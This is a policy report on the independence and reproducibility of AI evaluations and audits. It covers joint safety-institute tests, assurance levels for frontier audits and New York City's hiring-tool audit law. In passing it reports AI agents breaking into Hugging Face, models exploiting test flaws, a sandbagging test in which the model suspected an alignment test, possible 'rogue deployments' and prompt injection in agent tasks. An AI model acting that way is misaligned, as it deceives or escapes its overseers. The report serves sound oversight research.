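Developers usually pick their own evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all of its evaluators, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result, but even a fixed fee can influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract, as the history of credit ratings suggests.

METR avoids part of this problem by accepting no money from AI companies and no donations from the employees of frontier developers. It is funded by gifts from foundations, individuals and UK AISI, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it uses large amounts of free computing power from the companies it evaluates, and it still needs their permission for access.

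Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two groups are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. During the autumn assessment, one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Edwards called the idea of seating auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

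Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Rules about friendships and future jobs are harder to write, though waiting periods like those in financial auditing would help with the jobs. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence that METR can speak freely, but they do not show what would happen if an honest report threatened a major release.

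The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee auditors. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. According to the proposal, safety claims for AI systems now rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they select. That claim leaves out CAISI and UK AISI, but those bodies also depend on developers' cooperation.

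The plan takes central payment and assigned auditors from arrangements like the Gujarat experiment. Assigning assessors would be harder than it was in Gujarat because few people are qualified, and some of them have already worked for the company they would assess. The factories there also had to be audited, whereas under an opt-in system a developer that expected a bad result could stay out and keep hiring its own evaluator.

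## Whether different testers get the same result

A scheme that assigns evaluators to developers, like the proposed federal clearinghouse, is fair only if competent evaluators would get similar results for the same developer. Back-checks and legal limits on test scores depend on the same assumption. The most direct evidence comes from government institutes that have tested the same models together since 2024.

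### The joint testing exercises

These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). UK AISI (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI says the network aims to build "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring what advanced AI can do.

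In the pilot, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. On GSM8K, a test made up of school math problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but the scores were 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how staff then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's output and to the way the software picked out the model's final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so the test setup had caused more than half of the errors it first counted.

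The three institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions cannot be answered from the passage. They deliberately wrote different prompts for this test.

| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 |

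Debugging could not close this gap, because nobody had made a mistake. Each institute had measured the same model under different but reasonable conditions.

In the second exercise, in early 2025, institutes from every member except the US tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and violent crime. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, and that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. A third AI model also graded the answers and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones, 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, and less than 9% in each of the other languages.

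The same nine participants tested AI agents in the third exercise, in mid-2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The first part tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. In the second part, the British, EU and Australian institutes ran two other models on two public sets of hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time.

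The two later exercises were much larger than the pilot but provide less evidence on whether separate testers agree, because Singapore ran the main multilingual and fraud tests itself, while most of the other institutes translated the prompts and graded the answers. The results mainly show how much graders and settings can change a score. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise published by the network. Singapore and South Korea have also tested agents together, according to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026).

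### Why scores differ

Prompts changed scores on SQuAD2.0 by more than nine points, and their effect is hard to predict. When the institutes added instructions to reason more carefully in the hacking exercises, one model's score on the easier set fell from 67.5% to 62.0%. The other model's score fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with a prompt that included a worked example. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from prompts in their overall statistical analysis, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

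The rest of the harness seems to matter more on long tasks. When the institutes removed one of the models' two main tools, success rates fell only slightly, because the models found ways to run the missing tool through the other. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available.

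A tester also decides how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may use on a task. In the joint exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. But in a later UK AISI test on simulated computer networks, raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Two institutes with different computing budgets could therefore get substantially different results for a newer model, and the one with the smaller budget would underestimate the model's abilities.

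The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. Of the 79 exercises in the easier hacking set, one model solved 45 on some but not all of its ten attempts, and the other model did so on 39. If a tester allows only one attempt, the results on those exercises depend partly on luck. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

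Graders caused some of the largest differences. Japan's institute compared the AI grader with human graders on 400 Japanese answers from one model. The humans judged 81 unacceptable. The AI grader flagged 41 of those and no others, so a tester relying on it would have reported a harmful-answer rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, it flagged 11 of the 30 answers that humans judged unacceptable. It often accepted answers that gave harmful help after an opening warning.

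Human graders are also an imperfect reference. The Japanese graders could see the AI grader's verdicts, which may have influenced theirs. A French and an English grader reached opposite conclusions about very similar answers on disabling copyright protection, because they disagreed about whether the details were specific enough to be useful.

Translation can change the question. In the Malay version of one prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. Another prompt was a request for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem is out of copyright in Canada, where the graders of the Cantonese answers worked.

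Two testers may also be running slightly different models under the same name. Hosting companies sometimes compress a model to save memory, and a developer can update a commercial model between two tests. Results also depend on settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier hacking set by about 39% but affected the other model much less.

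Finally, a model may have seen the test questions, or their answers, during training. It will then do better on a public test than on a private one of equal difficulty. An agent with web access may also find the answers during the test. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason. But a second team cannot repeat a private test unless the first team shares the questions in confidence.

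### Chance and a 45% limit

Even testers who do everything the same way will get different scores by chance. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of completing each of 200 tasks and gets one attempt at each. The standard error, a measure of chance variation, is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two testers' scores is about 4.9 points. In 95% of cases the two scores will be within 1.96 × 4.9, or about 9.6 points, of each other. One tester could report 36% and the other 45% without either having made a mistake.

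Now suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 45% of the tasks.

| Model's true success rate | Chance that one tester reports 45% or more | Chance that two testers disagree about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 16% |
| 45% | 53% | 50% |
| 50% | 93% | 13% |

A developer whose model has a true rate of 50% has a 7% chance of avoiding the safeguards with one test. If it hires three testers and publishes only the lowest score, much as bond issuers shopped for ratings, its chance rises to about 19%.

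The law could instead require safeguards unless the whole 95% range around the score is below 45%. With 200 tasks, a model would then have to score 38% or less to be exempt. A model with a true rate of 40% would score that low less than a third of the time, so this version of the rule would burden many developers whose models are under the limit.

More tasks would help. With 2,000, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and a model with a true rate of 40% would almost never score 45% or higher. But a larger test doesn't remove differences in method. If one tester's harness raises the model's true rate to 48% while another's leaves it at 40%, the two will disagree about whether the model reaches 45% almost every time, even with 2,000 tasks each.

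The example assumes that every task is equally uncertain. If both testers use the same tasks, and the model always solves some and always fails others, their scores will usually be closer than in the example.

### Agreement on a number that does not measure the risk

Measurement specialists call a test *repeatable* if the same tester gets the same result again and *reproducible* if another tester gets it too. A test is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is repeatable but not valid.

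In the joint exercise, one model solved about 67% of the easier hacking tasks and 10% of the harder ones. The choice of task set affected scores more than any setting the institutes varied. Other institutes could confirm both figures and still not know how dangerous the model would be if a criminal used it.

Faulty tasks cause similar problems. In one hacking exercise, the prompt named a file that did not exist, which caused four of a model's ten attempts to fail. Every institute using that prompt would have underestimated the model in the same way. Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its staff then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A second tester using the same automatic scoring would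 probably have confirmed the higher figure.

A model can seem safer than it is because it is incompetent. In the agent exercise, some tasks contained hidden malicious instructions, and both models resisted these better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which graded the Farsi answers, suspected that the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in that language as they become more capable.

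NIST writes that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurement is valid. Validity is also harder to check than agreement between testers. Banks can compare a model's predictions with the loans that later default. AI testers can likewise compare their results with later failures if those are common, such as leaked passwords, but not with catastrophes that have never happened.

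### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to first state what their test is meant to establish. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic harness and budget. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage. On this view, the three SQuAD2.0 scores need not conflict, because the American institute came closest to finding the model's best performance, while the British one measured how it performs with little help.

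OpenAI wants reports to describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget and the methods used to bring out its abilities. If a model's performance is still improving at the largest budget, the evaluator should present the score as a lower limit. Evaluators should also check for faulty tasks, leaked answers, refusals, exploited flaws and deliberate underperformance. To test for deliberate underperformance, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test.

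OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and it asks evaluators to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its own coding tool. Still, most of the advice would make dangerous abilities easier to find, and an outsider could adopt the list of disclosures without using any OpenAI product. The larger problem is that the guidance does not cover tests of whether a model tends to misbehave. OpenAI published the guidance less than two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

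### What the technical standards fix

Existing test-method standards settle some of these choices, mostly for simpler systems. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish TS 4213, a specification for measuring how well software classifies things, such as scans that do or do not show a tumor. It defines accuracy measures that different laboratories can calculate in the same way. It was not written for agents and does not specify which tools or how many tokens to give them. ISO and IEC are also developing 42119, a broader series on testing AI systems. Their better-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI.

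AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, specifies much more of the test, including categories of harm, prompts, a grading method and a scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". It keeps some prompts secret. Most of its grades compare a model with a set of reference models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. The institutes used 400 AILuminate prompts in the multilingual exercise, but they still had to make their own decisions about translation and grading.

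A NIST consortium is preparing a "zero draft" of a standard on AI testing, which it will pass to private standards bodies. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that the network (NAAIMES) has published a list of agreed practices and open questions. The network's later guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), starts with how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable tests.

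No standard yet sets an acceptable score across different uses. Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators first identify failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then judge the rest by comparing the system with its earlier version, human performance or similar products. It also calls for shared reporting standards, because results from different uses are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly presents the disclosures in its guidance as a foundation for standards. Agreeing on what to disclose is probably easier than agreeing on one harness, which could become outdated within months, and disclosure would at least let readers see why two scores differ.

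### Languages and regions

A common test could still be a poor test for most of the world. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Dias argues that people in rich countries have developed most AI tests, largely in English and around their own concerns. One widely used test of bias covers race, religion, gender and several other characteristics but not caste, a major source of discrimination in India. To adapt it, evaluators in India had to revise the questions, check that they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and develop new measures before they could run any experiments.

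The joint exercises support part of this argument. In the agent tests, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the multilingual exercise, however, the AI grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese, so a country's wealth does not fully explain these differences. Some problems may come from the particular grader or from how local graders interpret the rules.

Adan and colleagues are more concerned about who controls the tests. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and graded the Kiswahili results, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented role in running the models in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least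 one part of a joint test. Kenya could then check for itself whether a low score in Kiswahili came from the model, the translation or the grader.

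## A proposed scale of assurance for AI audits

Two testers can report the same score for a model after very different amounts of work. One may have spent three weeks sending prompts to a finished product, while the other read internal records for a year. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale to show readers how much work and access a conclusion is based on. Their paper appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit led by Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI.

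The proposal defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information, so most tests that outsiders run today don't qualify. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but not slower changes such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

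### The four levels

An AI Assurance Level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. At each higher level, the auditor checks more directly and takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions of one system through an API, the model's written reasoning, some documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
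| 2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness, selective reporting, policies that staff ignore | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, compromised hardware, collusion among several parties |
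| 4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues call Level 1 achievable now and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They expected Level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They considered Level 3 very difficult and Level 4 then infeasible, but thought Level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Level 4 could support an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

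### An invented audit at two levels

Suppose a company called Larkspur sells a model called Heron. Larkspur's policy is to add safeguards to any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The policy also requires the head of safety to approve every release in advance. Larkspur reports that Heron solved 11% and releases it without the extra safeguards.

In a Level 1 audit, a small team gets API access for three weeks. It runs 200 similar tasks of its own, and Heron solves 26 (13%). The auditors read the release policy, and the head of safety tells them that she approves every release. They report no evidence that Heron exceeds the limit. They have taken Larkspur's word that it gave them the version it sells and that staff follow the policy.

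A Level 2 audit takes five months and includes test logs and release records. The logs show that Larkspur ran its hacking test three times, each with a larger computing budget. Heron scored 11%, 16% and 29%, and the company published only the lowest figure. The auditors also find that business customers get a version of Heron with a web browser, which solves 62 of the auditors' 200 tasks, or 31%. They pick five of the last ten releases at random and find that the head of safety approved one of them four days after its launch. They conclude that Heron exceeds Larkspur's own limit, that the company reported its results selectively and that it broke its release rule at least once.

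Heron is the same model in both audits, but the auditors have better grounds for the unfavorable conclusion than they had for the favorable one. Level 2 still has gaps. If Larkspur had broken its rule on two of the ten releases, a random sample of five would miss both 22% of the time. An executive who trained a secret model on unlisted computers could probably keep it out of the auditors' samples.

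### Why audit the whole company

Brundage has continued to argue for auditing the organizations that build AI instead of individual models, including on a podcast with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein and Brundage, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). The main reason given in the January paper is that an auditor can correctly assess what they examine but still misjudge the risk. The paper calls this an "abstraction error" and describes four ways it can happen.

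An auditor may examine the wrong model. Developers keep many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and custom versions for single customers, so a developer with a well-controlled main product may also have a riskier internal model. Some of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in were never meant for release.

The configuration may also differ from the one the auditor tested, as it did when Larkspur sold business customers a version of Heron with a browser.

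Parts of an AI system that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that lets it use many tools over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a dangerous model low.

A company may secure its public product but leave its model files poorly protected. A thief who copies the files can run the model without any of the product's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

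They therefore want auditors to look at models, computing hardware and management together. Hardware records matter because computing time that a company cannot account for may point to an undisclosed training run.

Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine the training process. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo argued in July that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, may appear partway through training and disappear before the final version, the one everybody tests. Apollo proposes that third parties examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. The Hugging Face case gives this some support. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that later training reinforced it. METR could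 not investigate how the behavior arose in training because the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded that question.

The case for auditing whole companies fits poorly with the recommendation that Level 1 be the minimum. A Level 1 audit covers one system and, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, provides little information about the rest of the company. A developer could meet the minimum while most of the errors that company-wide audits are meant to catch remained possible.

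### Overseeing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit overseer of AI auditors, modeled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect audits and revoke the credentials of auditors who seriously violated the standards. To check an audit, it might ask another auditor to repeat the work with the same access. Governments would approve its standards, and several could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and audit industries.

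As a private body, the overseer could offer higher salaries than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. It might also face lawsuits like those US accountants have brought against the PCAOB's power to punish them. Sharing control among governments could add to the difficulty, since each would have to enforce the decisions of a board it only partly appointed. Until such a body exists, AVERI expects to do some similar work through what Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls "soft pressure".

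Under a separate accreditation program, auditors would qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialties such as biosecurity. Unaccredited experts could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues suggest training professors and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. Recruitment will still be hard. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Companies under audit often hire the same experts on generous terms.

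Audit conclusions would expire if the model version, safety settings or form of release they cover changed enough to matter. Auditors could check slow-changing matters, such as safety culture and incident procedures, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the public API's behavior.

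If Larkspur gave Heron a new tool after the audit, the conclusion about Heron's hacking skill would lapse, but the one about the late approval would stand. A slightly looser filter is a harder case, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change should count. A developer would hardly ever have a valid conclusion if every small update ended it, but customers would often rely on outdated findings if only major releases did.

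### Assigning a level

Each level combines a length of time, a depth of access, a set of methods and rules on independence, and real audits do not always match a level on all four. Level 1 normally includes tests of the model. METR ran no new tests for its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, but Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first Level 1 audits. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic in autumn 2026 had the internal data, interviews and length of a Level 2 audit, but METR did not try the unreleased models, so careful readers could easily disagree about its level.

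Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and want the overseer to define them more rigorously. They also propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An existing standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers topics such as conflicts of interest, limits on access and restrictions on publication. AVERI staff helped write it, but Brundage considers it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard". According to Krywko, no standard defined a rigorous AI audit as of September 2026. Without one, a company could look for the auditor willing to report the highest assurance level. An auditor's list of what it took on trust is useful even if nobody agrees on the level.

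### Confidence and safety

Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. But all four of their sample conclusions are favorable, because they expect companies to fix many problems before the auditor publishes. Companies would also have a strong incentive to advertise "Level 3" more prominently than the findings, and buyers could easily mistake it for a safety grade.

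To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level, conclusions and reservations. That helps only if auditors have a standard to judge the company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards, so auditors would often have to use limits the company wrote itself, like Larkspur's 20%. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adds that audits do not ensure accountability, because they only produce information for others to act on.

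### The cost of deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The researchers expect automation to lower these costs, though auditors may need to spend the savings on closer checks as the risks grow.

The estimates for the higher levels may be too low. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR needed AI to read them. A routine audit would involve fewer records from any single event, but Level 3 requires years of continuous monitoring. The largest developers could still afford several million dollars, and may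 worry more about leaks and the demands on their staff.

### AVERI's funders

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million goal, meant to cover 14 staff for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors include foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and current and former employees of frontier developers. None supplies a majority of the money. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

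The insurer has a commercial interest in the spread of audits. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer donated because audits help check whether companies comply with the standards it writes. That interest is a reason to be somewhat cautious about AVERI's claims that insurance will drive demand for audits. The employees who donated may own shares in their companies, which could lose value after a harsh audit or gain value after a mild one. Brundage responds that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

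The funding does not seem to have distorted the scale, since the higher levels would place heavy demands on the donors' employers. AVERI also says it does not plan to become a commercial auditor. The conflicts would matter more if it began grading other people's audits, or if its "gold standard" became compulsory. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested paying auditors from pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The January paper would require outside funding only from Level 3 upward.

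### Pilots since January

In August 2026, AVERI took part in a trial of a secure access method. An outsider who tests a model through its developer's API normally has to reveal the test questions, and the developer could later train on them. Running the model independently would avoid this, but developers almost never hand over their most advanced models. Google DeepMind (2026) described the trial as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, meaning that Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's files.

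OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the model and the test prompts were both placed in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. Each side had to approve the software before it ran. AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's institute then tested it with its own prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its test. It gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no score.

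This was real progress from a 2024 trial, which used the much older GPT-2 and a five-row sample of questions. Even so, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model that fitted on one chip. MINT Research reports that the extra computing cost was probably under 5%, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The trial makes it easier to test a model without leaking secrets, but it did not examine how Google manages risk.

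METR has come closer to auditing whole companies. For the study in its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. It published this before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

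Level 3 still looks unlikely by early 2027. It would require auditors to see all major training runs as they happen and to give unredacted reports to an oversight body that does not yet exist.

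## AI audits required by law in New York City and Illinois

METR's studies and AVERI's trial were voluntary for the developers, but New York City and Illinois have made some AI audits compulsory. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and Illinois will require annual audits of the largest frontier developers from January 2028. The New York law is narrower, but it has been in force long enough for researchers and state officials to see how employers respond.

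### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* governs software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion, such as a program that scans résumés. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. Under the city's rules, the auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

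The main measure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not by age or disability.

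Under the "four-fifths rule" in federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of possible discrimination, and AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* describes auditors flagging ratios below that level. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can publish it and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the published ratio in a discrimination claim.

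The ratio is easy to calculate, and two auditors with the same records should get the same answer. Most tests of frontier models are not this reproducible. But a good ratio doesn't show that a tool is useful for hiring, because a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. In a small group, chance alone can produce a low ratio. If a tool is equally likely to select or reject every applicant, there is a 13% chance that it will select seven or fewer of a group of 20, which would put that group's ratio below 0.80 against a large group with a 50% selection rate.

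Employers that use the same tool may also share one audit based on their combined records, as long as each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The combined figure can hide a problem at one of them, as in this invented case:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
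| Both together | 480 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

Employer A could post the 0.96 and comply with the law.

### How many employers published an audit

New York City's law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters consider the score alongside a résumé and an interview can decide that the law does not cover it, and it does not have to tell anyone.

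Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black (2023), in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies with public audit results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society then reported on a larger search. For the study, 155 student investigators looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers and recorded what the search was like for a job applicant. They found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices for 13 (3.3%). Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents the law requires.

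The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting those numbers. An employer with no posted audit may have broken the law, but it may also use no such tool or have judged its tool exempt. A student looking at a website cannot tell which, and finding out would require the power to question employers, so the study could not determine how many of the other 373 employers were violating the law.

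More audits had appeared by early November 2024, when Metaxa et al. (2025) finished collecting all they could find. They had 116, but nobody knows how many there should have been. They described extensive difficulties in locating and saving the documents and extracting the figures.

### The state's review of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's article, the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff called the problems potential because a full investigation might clear some of the companies,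 but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. That count is a poor measure of how often employers broke the law, since applicants have to know about a tool to complain about it. According to DiNapoli's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them. The department also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither the tool nor an audit, so enforcement was least effective against the employers that disclosed little.

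New York City has promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises companies not to assume that an audit supplied by their vendor complies, and suggests a legally confidential review by outside lawyers. Such a review may well lead an employer to fix a biased tool, but it also lets the employer see any bad results privately before deciding whether the law covers the tool.

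### Whether a thin audit is worse than none

Critics of laws like this one say that weak audits falsely reassure people. An applicant who learns that a hiring tool was independently audited will probably assume that it met some requirement, but in New York the auditor only had to calculate the ratios. Employers and vendors can advertise the audit without checking whether the tool predicts who will be good at the job. The published audits may also come from the better tools, because an employer whose tool has an embarrassing ratio has more reason to conclude that the tool is exempt.

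But applicants had no figures before 2023. A published ratio of 0.60 gives a regulator or a journalist a starting point for an investigation. Metaxa and co-authors could study 116 audits, and the comptroller's staff could find the department's mistakes, only because the law made employers post the audits. An employer that expects to publish a ratio every year also has a reason to keep the records needed to calculate it.

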